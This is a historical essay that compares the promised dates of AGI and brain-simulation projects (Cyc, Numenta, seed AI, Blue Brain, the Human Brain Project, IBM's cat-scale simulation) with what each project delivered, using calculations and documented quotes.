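Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because two of his earlier programs had each stopped producing much of interest after a while. He wrote the first, the Automated Mathematician, in the 1970s. It began with about a hundred simple concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for combining them, and it rediscovered prime numbers, among other things. Its successor could also invent new rules. Lenat concluded that a machine needed a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it could go on learning by itself, and that people would have to type this knowledge in.

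Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) describes Cyc's method as writing facts about the world as statements of logic, then finding ways to combine them into conclusions. A hospital project shows why this takes so many facts. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could ask Cyc to find "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation on the sac around the heart. To answer, a logical system needs facts specifying that this operation is a kind of surgery, which laboratory results show bacteria, and that "after" refers to the dates of the two events. A person would not think to mention most of this. The advantage is that the system can show every step it took to select a patient.

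Peter Kassan, a computer scientist who wrote a sceptical history of AI for Skeptic magazine, collected Lenat's forecasts. Lenat predicted that by 1994 Cyc would contain 30 to 50 percent of "consensus reality", the knowledge that people share. Kassan observed that nobody can check this figure without knowing how much consensus reality there is. Lenat also predicted that by 1994 Cyc would read texts by itself and ask about what it did not understand, and that by 2001 it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Cyc met neither goal. A progress report in 1990 was already more cautious, with a best case in which Cyc would provide the foundation for true AI in 2015.

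Lenat's team entered far more facts into Cyc than it had planned, but the project still failed. The statement of aims that Wang quotes expected at least a million. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $7 per assertion. Anybody who had tracked progress by the number of facts would have thought Cyc was ahead of schedule, but the ability to learn by reading, which was supposed to follow, never came.

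Outside tests would have revealed the problem earlier, but Cyc never built up a record on public benchmarks, so the best outside evidence is how customers used it. In 2016 the company Lucid was selling Cyc's knowledge to hospitals, banks and financial firms and developing a personal assistant. MIT Technology Review reported that the Cleveland Clinic project needed new knowledge and a new interface for doctors. People were therefore still adding what Cyc needed for each job, more than twenty years after it was supposed to be learning from texts. The work was useful, but an expert system from the 1980s boom would have needed the same kind of preparation.

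R.V. Guha, Lenat's main collaborator, had doubts much earlier. He left in 1994 and said the following year that "Cyc is generally viewed as a failed project". He found the idea of typing in knowledge interesting but thought the team had a poor way of representing that knowledge.

Lenat was right that a general system needs a lot of knowledge about the world, and Wolfram agrees, but Lenat was wrong about how the system had to acquire it. Kassan illustrates the difficulty with a well-known pair of sentences in which a committee denied a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the group in the first sentence and the committee in the second. Kassan thought no program could work this out without a store of knowledge about committees and protests. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, using knowledge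 they learned from text in training.

### Numenta: a theory of the cortex as software

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, had money and a reputation when he started Numenta. In March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that the company would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Kassan mentions no date for that goal in describing the launch, so Numenta does not count as having missed a deadline.

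Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, is mainly a memory that stores sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. Numenta built software on this idea, called Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). When HTM monitors a computer server, for example, it represents each reading as a pattern of active cells, learns which patterns usually follow which, and predicts which ones could come next. If the actual pattern was not among its predictions, something unusual has happened.

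Only a small fraction of the cells are active at a time, as in the brain, which makes patterns easy to tell apart. In a typical setup 40 of 2,048 cells are active, so two unrelated patterns share less than one active cell on average (40 × 40 / 2,048 ≈ 0.8). Two patterns that share 20 are almost certainly related, even though half of their active cells differ. Unlike most neural networks, the software also keeps learning while it runs, which Voss considered essential.

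Numenta built this method into a product called Grok, which predicted and detected anomalies in streams of data, a narrow use of a general theory. The company later used the idea of sparse activity to make ordinary deep learning networks run faster, and in 2024 it began the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source effort to continue the work on the cortex. After 21 years, Numenta has not built human-level AI. Hawkins could still be right about the cortex, because a correct theory of one part of the brain could leave out much of what a mind needs.

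### The Singularity Institute's seed AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000, originally planned to write a "seed AI", a program of limited ability that could improve its own design. The improved version would make further improvements, and so on until the system was much more intelligent than people. Voss hoped his own system would improve itself in a similar way once it understood how it worked.

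*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out the institute's theory of what such a mind would need. It divided general intelligence into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence is made up of many specialised, interdependent processes, so there was no single trick to discover.

Whether a seed AI would take off depends on how quickly the improvements run out. Suppose the first rewrite adds an amount g to the program's ability, and each later rewrite adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed g / (1 − r). When r is one half, for example, the limit is twice the first improvement. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Lenat's self-improving programs of the 1970s and early 1980s had run out of ideas. The designers of a seed AI could only guess r,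 because the program did not exist, and any date they gave for it depended on that guess.

The institute dropped the plan because Yudkowsky came to believe that a self-improving AI could be catastrophic unless its makers first knew how to specify its goals precisely and keep them stable through every rewrite. Nobody knew how to do this, so the institute worked on that problem instead, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Because it stopped for this reason and not after a failed attempt, its case provides no evidence about whether its design would have worked. A list that recorded only whether each project produced AGI would obscure this by putting the institute next to Adaptive A.I.

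### Programmes that set no date

Some researchers with equally large ambitions did not promise a date. The stated goal of Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), for example, is "to build a thinking machine", in four stages, each of which gives the system a more expressive logic. The statement of aims on Wang's page has no schedule for any of the stages.

NARS assumes that a mind never has enough knowledge or time, so it has to draw conclusions from whatever evidence it has and revise them later. It gives each belief two numbers. If w is the number of relevant observations and w⁺ the number that support the belief, then

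frequency = w⁺ / w,  confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. A system that has seen one bird, which flew, believes that birds fly with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten birds, nine of which flew, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. The second belief allows for exceptions and is also harder to overturn. A logic of this kind can be right or wrong, useful or useless, whenever the thinking machine arrives, so other researchers can judge it without waiting for a deadline.

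LIDA, which Stan Franklin developed at the University of Memphis, combines several theories from psychology and neuroscience in one model. It runs in short cycles, in which it perceives its situation, selects the most important part for attention, and chooses an action. Longer thoughts take many cycles. The developers hoped for a "theory of everything" of cognition, but their statement of aims included no target date. They also wanted other researchers to use the model to discuss and compare AGI designs.

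Neither programme has produced AGI, and both were still active in 2026. They had less need than the companies to promise results by a date, because a university group can publish a paper on a new inference rule, while a start-up usually needs to persuade investors that a product is near. The forecasts that people remember from this period therefore come disproportionately from founders who were raising money, which makes them a poor sample of what AGI researchers as a group believed.

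### Designs and budgets

Records like these can show what a team promised and what it delivered, but they are much weaker evidence of why a design failed. Each venture had one design, one team and one budget, and nobody repeated the attempt with any of these changed. Voss's system may have failed because its method of learning was too simple, because his programmers spent years on call centres, or because a desktop computer was not powerful enough.

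Comparing different projects only partly solves this problem. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that the four largest AGI projects active in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain simulation projects, and that the largest project had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI used deep learning but also had far more people and money, so the comparison does not show how much of their success came from the method and how much from the resources.

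Cyc is the closest thing to a test of whether a hand-built design needed only more work. It received 2,000 person-years of work, about twelve times the 165 that Goertzel budgeted for his artificial toddler in 2010. That is an average of 50 people over 40 years, the same number that Voss now wants to add. Cyc still missed its goals, which is good evidence against entering common sense by hand but weaker evidence against designs meant to learn for themselves, as Voss's was.

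None of these ventures had nearly as much money as deep learning later received. Goertzel's planned budget was $5 million a year, and nobody knows what his design or Voss's would have achieved with a thousand times that. But this uncertainty does not excuse the predicted dates. Voss knew how small his company was when he gave its projection of three to six years.

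## Case record: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The brain simulation projects had far more money than Goertzel or Voss. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer and ran until the end of 2024. The Human Brain Project, which Markram founded and at first led, ran from 2013 to 2023 and received €607 million. Markram said several times that a computer model of the whole human brain was about ten years away. Neither project built one, though thousands of researchers now use the maps and software they produced.

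### From rat neurons to a simulated column

Blue Brain began with a single neocortical column from a two-week-old rat. Markram's laboratory had been collecting data on this tissue for about ten years. He chose that age because researchers can see the neurons in a slice of young brain most clearly, and he preferred rats because mouse neurons are too small for some of the recordings. Nature's *Brain in a Box* (2012) puts the data set at some 20,000 experiments from many laboratories. The team turned the data into a working model in six steps:

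1. Researchers kept thin slices of rat cortex alive, attached fine glass pipettes to several neurons at a time, and recorded how each neuron responded to current and how it affected the others. They also traced the neurons' branches in three dimensions.
2. They sorted the neurons into types by shape and electrical behaviour, and worked out the statistics of each type. Software repaired the branches that slicing had damaged.
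3. The software generated as many neurons of each type as the column needed, with small variations so that no two were identical.
4. It gave each model neuron ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane that produce electrical pulses, and adjusted them until the neuron fired as real neurons of its type do.
5. It placed the neurons in their layers and found every point where an output branch of one touched an input branch of another. It then shifted and turned the neurons until the touches matched the statistics of real tissue, and made some of them into synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
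6. Blue Gene, the IBM supercomputer, ran the finished column. In the simplest arrangement each processor handled one neuron.

The electrical part of the model uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The software divides each neuron into as many as 10,000 small compartments and calculates the voltage V across the membrane of each one:

C dV/dt = I − Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ)

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments and from synapses. Each type of ion channel i has a conductance gᵢ, which measures how easily current passes through it at that moment, and a voltage Eᵢ at which no current flows. The conductances depend on the voltage, so a small change in voltage can open many channels at once and set off a pulse, or spike. The computer must solve these equations for every compartment at every small step of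 simulated time. BBC News' *Artificial brain '10 years away'* (2009) quotes Markram's rule of thumb that simulating one neuron takes one laptop.

Blue Brain's first machine had 8,192 processors. Markram estimated in 2006 that it could simulate up to 100,000 detailed neurons, or 100 million if the software treated each neuron as a single point.

The finished column combined data from many animals. In *InSilico*, a documentary that followed Blue Brain for ten years (Hutton, 2021), the neuroscientist Idan Segev, who worked with the project, compared the model to a car made from parts of a Mercedes, a Volkswagen and something else. He hoped brains were similar enough for the parts to fit.

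In 2008 the team gave the column a simulated electrical pulse. According to Markram's 2012 Scientific American article, *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, spikes spread between the layers and moved back and forth, as they do in living slices, and the activity continued for a while after the pulse ended. Nobody had programmed this pattern. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist then at MIT, was not impressed and asked Hutton how anybody would have known if the pattern had been wrong. Blue Brain addressed this question by comparing the model with laboratory experiments, which took most of the next seven years.

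### Markram's forecasts

The most cautious forecast in the record came from Markram. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports that he said of Blue Brain in a May 2006 talk, "It may not be completed in our lifetime". He had been much bolder in a journal article three months earlier, writing that a cell-by-cell model of the entire brain would probably take the next decade, and that detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human one, were likely "in the near future". He allowed that he might be wrong by a decade or two. Markram therefore made both bold and cautious forecasts within a few months, rather than starting out cautious and becoming bold later.

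In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED. He made similar claims during the Human Brain Project, some of which appear in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) and in Hutton's film.

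| Made | Goal | Date | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Highly accurate rat column | About 2008 | None | Initial model in 2007, tested version published in 2015 |
| February 2006 | Entire brain, cell by cell, species not stated | About 2016 | None | Missed |
| May 2006 | Accurate replica of the human brain | Perhaps not "in our lifetime" | None | Open |
| July 2009 | Human brain | 2019 | None | Missed |
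| June 2012 | First simulations of the human brain | About 2020 | Enough funding and a much faster computer | Missed at the planned level of detail |
| About 2013 | Human brain, cell by cell | About 2023 | None reported | Missed |
| 2014 | "Exquisitely detailed" mouse brain | 2018 | None | Missed, still in preparation in 2024 |

In 2006, 2009 and about 2013, Markram each time said a whole-brain model was roughly ten years away. The only goal his team arguably reached near its target date was the column model. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* records an initial model in November 2007, within the two years he had allowed. But he had promised a "highly accurate" model, and the team did not publish a validated version until October 2015.

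Members of the project later remembered the 2009 forecast as conditional. Eilif Muller, one of its senior scientists, told Hutton that Markram had said "if you give me enough money". Hutton could not recall any mention of money in the talk, and the sentence BBC News quoted has no such condition. By 2012 Markram had added one, writing that the goal was achievable only with the necessary support, but that does not make the 2009 forecast conditional.

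Some of these dates may not have been estimates. Near the end of the film, Markram says that "you have to put an urgency onto something" to make it happen, and that a detour of a year does not change where the work is going. Hutton also filmed him and his colleagues discussing which year to name. They considered 2030 and 2050, and somebody suggested 2040 as a compromise. A leader can reasonably set a demanding date to motivate a team, but outsiders who hear it will take it for a forecast.

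### One doubling every five months

Anybody could have checked the 2009 forecast with a short calculation. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the column had about 10,000:

86,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 8,600,000 ≈ 2²³

The model therefore had to double in size 23 times in ten years, or about once every five months. According to Nature, Markram's own plans assumed that available computing power doubled roughly every 18 months. At that rate, computing power would double fewer than seven times in ten years, about a hundredfold increase, and 23 doublings would take until about the start of 2044.

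He could have closed part of the gap by buying a larger computer. Blue Brain's machine had four racks, while a full Blue Gene had 64 racks and 16 times the peak speed, a gain of four doublings. That still leaves 19 doublings, or about one every six months.

Markram had made a similar calculation in 2006. Blue Gene could handle at most 100,000 neurons and a human brain has 100 billion, so he concluded that computing power needed to grow about a millionfold. He thought more efficient software could save a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips could add up to 100, and custom chips could add another 10 to 100. If the reprogrammable chips gave the full factor of 100, the combined gain would be between 100,000 and 10 million. He therefore suggested that simulating a human brain might be possible in principle with the technology of the time. Each factor was plausible separately, but the conclusion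 required several untested improvements to all succeed and their gains to multiply without overlapping.

His forecast of computer speeds was fairly accurate. In 2012 he wrote that simulating a human brain would need an exascale machine, one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and he expected such machines around 2020. Frontier, in the United States, became the first to pass that speed on the standard test in 2022. No cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain followed, so supercomputer speed cannot have been the only obstacle.

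By February 2012, Blue Brain had simulated 100 connected columns, or about a million neurons. That was a hundredfold increase in two and a half years, slightly faster than the ten-year plan required. Someone who counted only neurons would have thought the project was on schedule, just as someone who counted Cyc's facts would have been reassured about Cyc. The next tenfold increase took more than seven years. In August 2019, a month after the TED deadline, Blue Brain announced a wiring model of the whole mouse neocortex with 10 million neurons, intended as the basis for later simulations. The number of neurons in its models had doubled once a year on average over the decade, and the new model had about one neuron for every 8,600 in a human brain.

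A hologram that holds a conversation would also have to run at about the speed of a living brain. Around 2010, Muller told Hutton that the first really large simulation took eight hours to produce four seconds of activity. That is 7,200 times slower than a living brain, so matching it would take almost 13 more doublings in speed.

### The missing biology

The model lacked facts that a faster computer could not have supplied. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and nobody could measure how they connect its neurons. Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist who studies wiring, told Hutton that researchers did not know the full wiring of even one cortical neuron. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, complained that data collected by laboratories under different conditions had no common format. Their most serious objection was that nobody had formulated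 biological hypotheses for the large simulations to test.

Markram agreed that the connections could not be measured but denied that this mattered. He argued in 2012 that a developing fetus builds a brain by following rules, so researchers who knew the rules could generate the connections without observing them all. He told Hutton that the challenge was to find the minimum they had to measure to reconstruct the brain. His team made some progress in 2015, when it published an algorithm that predicted the positions of nearly 40 million synapses in a small block of tissue, using far less data than direct measurement would have needed.

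However, such rules leave out what a brain learns from experience. Markram accepted that the first whole-brain simulations would skip childhood, and that his team would have to connect the model to a virtual body before anyone could teach it skills or judge its intelligence. Even if the project had finished a simulated human brain on time in 2019, the simulation would still have had to learn to speak before it could give a conference talk.

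The critics also doubted that the right behaviour would emerge once the parts were in place. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, compared the approach to repairing a broken watch. Someone with all the pieces who knows how they fit together can make the watch run, but most neuroscientists do not think they know what all the relevant pieces are. They might end up with "a bunch of parts" that "doesn't tell time". Seung wanted milestones that would show whether the work was on track before a complete brain existed. A simulated mouse that could find its way through a maze would have been a good one. Blue Brain tried to connect its model to a virtual mouse body, but by the end of filming in 2019 it had no model that could show any behaviour.

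In 2012, Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, made a forecast that has held up better than Markram's. He said he could not imagine anyone obtaining Blue Brain's level of detail for more than a few regions of the rodent brain within ten years. Twelve years later, Blue Brain still used simplified models for the less well-known parts of the mouse brain and inferred data where it had no measurements.

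### The Human Brain Project and the open letter

The European Union announced in December 2009 that it would support two ten-year "flagship" research projects with about €1 billion each. Markram had sat on the advisory group that endorsed the scheme, and he soon organised an entry. The Human Brain Project's proposal of October 2010 gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". It called for supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest at the time. The models were to control robots, whose memory and behaviour researchers would compare with those of animals and people. The proposal described even the simplest behaviour, such as getting around obstacles, as a potential major breakthrough, which was a more realistic indication of how far off a simulated human brain was than the promise of a talking hologram.

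Twenty-three proposals entered the competition and six reached the final. In January 2012 Markram defended his at a meeting in Bern, where other neuroscientists attacked it. Rodney Douglas, in whose laboratory Markram had once studied, argued that neuroscientists knew so little that the field needed many people trying different ideas. Others thought a model with so much detail would be as hard to understand as a real brain. Markram replied that neuroscientists had no other plan for understanding the brain as a whole, and that the new facility would be open to models of every kind. A year later his project and one on the material graphene won.

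The dispute grew into a public protest in 2014, after the work had begun. The project's three-person executive committee, which included Markram, planned to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, thought and behaviour. Eighteen laboratories lost their place. On 7 July more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which said that the project was "not on course". They asked for a thorough review of its science and management, and pledged not to apply for the associated "partnering projects" if the Commission ignored them. About 750 people had signed by September. Mainen, who helped to write the letter, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project was a narrow computing effort without a realistic plan for understanding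 the brain, "contrary to how it was sold".

The project's leaders replied that they were saddened by the letter but recognised that the signatories had important concerns. New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* quotes their statement that the fundamental objective was "to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities worldwide". The Commission said it took the criticism seriously and was confident that a review already under way would deal with it. Swissinfo reported that the Commission also said the exact orientation of the project "is part of the project itself". On that view, changing direction was a normal part of the research, but it also left outsiders with no fixed goal against which to measure success.

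A mediation committee then recommended large changes. Its first recommendation, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), was to set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the planned time. It also recommended having fewer priorities and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. Markram lost the leadership of the project and continued with Blue Brain.

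He has explained the revolt as a quarrel over money and as resistance to a new way of doing science. He told Scientific American in 2023 that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". Money was part of it, since the letter followed directly from the plan to drop the 18 laboratories. But money does not explain the main scientific objections, which Seung, Martin and others had made years before anyone lost a grant.

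### What the projects delivered

In October 2015, Blue Brain published its main result in Cell, a digital reconstruction of a small block of rat cortex, to which 82 scientists contributed. The simulated tissue reproduced several findings from experiments on living animals. Blue Brain says in its own timeline that the copy "behaves like a real part of the brain". This is fair if it refers to patterns of electrical activity, but the simulated tissue had no senses and no body. Cori Bargmann, a neuroscientist who had helped to plan the American brain research programme, called the paper an amazing tour de force, though she thought the simulations were in their infancy. Mainen found nothing striking in it "except that it was a lot of work".

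The Human Brain Project's best-known results came from other methods. Its researchers combined maps of more than 200 brain areas into a three-dimensional atlas, using several people's brains to show how anatomy varies. They used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. The atlas is part of EBRAINS, an online platform of brain data, models and simulation tools. According to the Commission's foreword to the assessment by Pipa and colleagues, more than 10,000 people use the platform.

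The project also supported a clinical trial of computer models for epilepsy surgery, which began in 2019 and recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals. Researchers build a model of each patient's brain from scans and other measurements, and use it to estimate where seizures start and how well different operations might work. The trial had not reported results when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024. These models represent the average activity of large groups of neurons, so they need far less computing power than Blue Brain's method. The part of the project closest to helping patients therefore left out most of the detail that Markram considered essential. In Helmholtz's *A key for further brain research* (2023), Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, names the atlas, the personalised brain models and the research on consciousness as highlights,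 but does not mention a simulated human brain.

Other scientists thought the project had achieved too little. Yves Frégnac, who remained a member of the project after criticising it in 2014, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and did not find one.

A shortage of money explains only part of this. The project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, or about three-fifths of its budget, but completed a much smaller fraction of a human brain simulation. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, while Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. The lower figure is more likely, because Frégnac and Laurent wrote in 2014 that about €430 million was to come from the Commission and that partners would have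 to raise most of the rest. If the lower figure is right, the Commission paid nearly all it had planned to, and most of the shortfall was in the partners' contributions. Markram had also set the date in his 2009 TED talk, before the EU announced the competition.

### How the goal became an easier one

Both projects ended by declaring success, but against different goals from the ones that had made them famous.

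| Year | Who stated the goal | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Markram | Accurate simulations of mammalian brains, and eventually an understanding of how intelligence emerges |
| 2009 | Markram | A human brain within ten years |
| 2010 | Human Brain Project's proposal | Prepare the way for simulating the complete human brain |
| 2012 | Human Brain Project's formal application | A computing infrastructure for brain research, and ultimately a way to emulate the brain's computing abilities |
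| 2014 | Human Brain Project's leaders | Serve researchers in neuroscience, medicine and computing |
| 2024 | Pipa and colleagues | A shared infrastructure for collecting, analysing and modelling brain data |
| 2024 | Blue Brain | Software that can build model mouse brains, and parts of rat and human brains, semi-automatically |

Pipa and colleagues judge the Human Brain Project by its infrastructure aim, and by that standard it did well. It exceeded 9 of the 15 performance indicators it had set itself, especially those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Measuring use of the platform is worthwhile, but a project could exceed all 15 indicators without getting closer to a simulated brain.

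The assessors quote the easier aim from the original grant application, which already put infrastructure first and treated emulating the brain's abilities as something to achieve "ultimately". From the start, then, the project's leader promised the public a simulated brain while the application committed the project to building tools. When the promise failed, the Commission could correctly say that the project had delivered its tools. Such a forecast is best scored on the version the public heard, with the contractual aim recorded separately.

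Blue Brain's goal changed more visibly. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines "mission accomplished" in 2024 as overcoming most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically, and cautions that the models are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The project's final home page describes the goal as the world's first biologically detailed simulation of the mouse brain, and doesn't mention the human brain that Markram had promised at TED. The software is a real achievement, with some 18 million lines of code and about 300 papers behind it. A non-profit foundation took it over in 2025 to offer researchers virtual laboratories where they can build and run their own models.

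A team that learns that simulating the human brain is out of reach should work on something it can finish, and many neuroscientists would have preferred tools and maps from the beginning. But changing the goal makes the project's record look better than it was, because a project that replaces its target whenever the target proves too hard will nearly always succeed. The record therefore has to include the original goal and the date it was stated.

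Markram told Hutton that the work was "much harder, much longer" than he had thought, but that a complete reconstruction was still inevitable. He may be right, since nobody has shown that it is impossible. But his forecast for 2019 was wrong, and the revised one has no date by which it could be proved wrong. The Commission defends the project by saying that it changed the field. Thomas Skordas, one of the Commission's senior officials, told Scientific American that when the project started hardly anyone believed in using big data or supercomputers to simulate the brain. But Blue Brain had been running simulations on a supercomputer for years by then.

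Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that it was not clear the project would have won the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". His view can't be tested, but the competition's rules support it. The EU wanted flagships to pursue a visionary goal, and it judged them partly on their scientific vision and their effect on society. Such a competition favours applicants who promise a great deal, whether they are unusually able or unusually optimistic. The winners' forecasts will therefore tend to be more optimistic than those of the field as a whole. In this case, the field's doubts were on record before the EU chose a winner.

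The penalty for missing the goal was small. At the time of the Bern meeting, one researcher feared that politicians would turn against all of neuroscience when the predictions failed. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the call three months later and granted the full amount in January 2024.

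## Brain simulations measured by number of neurons

Blue Brain was never the largest brain simulation of its time. Other teams used simpler model neurons, which needed less computing power, so they could run many more of them. In 2005, the year Blue Brain started, one researcher simulated as many neurons as the human brain has. IBM simulated about six times that number in 2012, but neither model could do anything that an animal does.

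### A human-sized model on 27 processors

On 27 October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished running a model with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses. According to his account, copied in Kulchenko's *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

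Most of the record-setting runs treated each neuron as a single point, not as thousands of compartments like Blue Brain's. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and sends a signal to the connected neurons. Izhikevich's neurons were more elaborate and imitated the firing patterns of several types of real neuron.

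The connections were the weaker part. Storing them at one byte per synapse would have taken a petabyte, far more than his cluster could hold, so the program must have generated them from statistical rules as it ran. Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* adds that this version could not learn because it had no plasticity, meaning its synapses could not change strength. It did produce some of the rhythms researchers record from real brains. Izhikevich was not very interested in size, and wrote that he had always wanted to model the "smallest, simplest, and slowest brain that exhibits intelligence".

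### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for SyNAPSE, a programme to develop electronics modelled on the brain. Its long-term target was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. IBM won one of the contracts and used large simulations to test ideas for a chip.

Modha (2009), who led the IBM team, compared the size of its simulations with animal cortexes. The team simulated 8 million neurons in December 2006 (40 percent of a mouse cortex), about 56 million in April 2007 (a rat cortex) and 1.6 billion in November 2009 (a cat cortex). The number of neurons doubled about every four and a half months, slightly faster than Markram needed to simulate a human brain by 2019. But the number of synapses grew about 170-fold while the computers' memory grew 144-fold, so most of the increase came from using larger computers.

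The cat-scale model consisted of point neurons connected by synapses that could change strength, and much of its wiring followed average figures from a study of cat cortex. In a demonstration, the team fed in an image of the IBM logo, and activity spread through the model's layers in a pattern that resembled recordings from real brains. Modha pointed out that the simulator was "NOT learning the IBM logo" and that the simulated cat "does not chase the rat".

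The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. A few days later Markram attacked it in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009) reports that he called it a "mass deception of the public" and said it did not reach the level of an ant's brain. His technical objection was that point neurons have no branches or detailed ion channels and so leave out "99.999% of the brain", according to the summary in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). In the letter, excerpted in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he guessed that Modha would next want to claim a simulation of the human brain. Four months earlier, Markram had himself promised to simulate one within ten years.

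Modha had a reasonable defence. He had already said that the model was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected journalists who called it a cat brain, insisting on "cat-SCALE". The prize was for computing, and spreading the work almost evenly over 147,000 processors was an achievement. A manager at the laboratory that owned the computer told Berkeley Lab that the runs had also helped to test the new machine.

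IBM wrote that its largest run corresponded to about 4.5 percent of the human cerebral cortex. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain* (2011) reported this as 4.5 percent of the brain's neurons, or about one billion. One billion is little more than 1 percent of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) said the dispute was mainly about what it means to model a cat brain. Markram cared about biological detail and Modha about size, but a model could have either without doing anything a cat does. Voss suggested judging a simulated cat brain by its behaviour instead, and said it should be able to control a robot. Both IBM's model and Blue Brain's more detailed one would have failed this test. IBM's had learned nothing and ran 83 to 1,000 times too slowly to steer a body.

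### More neurons than a human brain

In 2012 IBM ran a much larger model on Sequoia, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported in *10¹⁴* that the model had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. That is about six times as many neurons as a human brain and twice as many as an elephant brain. The timed runs simulated 500 steps of one millisecond, so the largest simulation took about 13 minutes to produce half a second of activity.

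Markram had been partly right about IBM's next step, but this time the team was more careful and said in its report that it had not built a "biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain". The model was a test of TrueNorth, IBM's planned chip, at the number of synapses DARPA had asked for. In *10¹⁴*, his announcement of the same run, Modha (2012) explains that the long-distance wiring between 77 regions was based on the macaque brain, while the program chose the connections within each region at random.

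The simulation did help show why IBM wanted a new kind of chip. Modha (2014) estimated that a conventional computer would need 12 gigawatts to run the simulation in real time, whereas a human brain uses 20 watts. IBM then demonstrated 16 TrueNorth chips working together, with 16 million neurons in total. Modha also describes a system, built with the team's later hardware, that runs IBM's Granite language models for 28 users at once. This use has little to do with simulating brains, since the models get their abilities from training on text.

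SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, was built mainly for speed. It has a million small processors, and its designers wanted it to simulate up to a billion simple neurons, about 1 percent of the number in a human brain, in real time. A simulation must run in real time to control a robot. But SpiNNaker is a platform for other researchers' models, and those researchers still have to work out how to wire a billion neurons usefully.

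### Why the count could rise without any gain in ability

The number of neurons a team can simulate depends mainly on memory, processors and the software that coordinates them. What a brain has learned depends largely on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The programs in these runs chose most connections at random to match averages, such as a neuron in one region connecting to 1 percent of the neurons in another. A simulation can therefore have as many neurons as a brain, and the same average connectivity, without containing what that brain has learned.

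Realistic rhythms are only weak evidence that a model is wired like the brain or works like it. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity.

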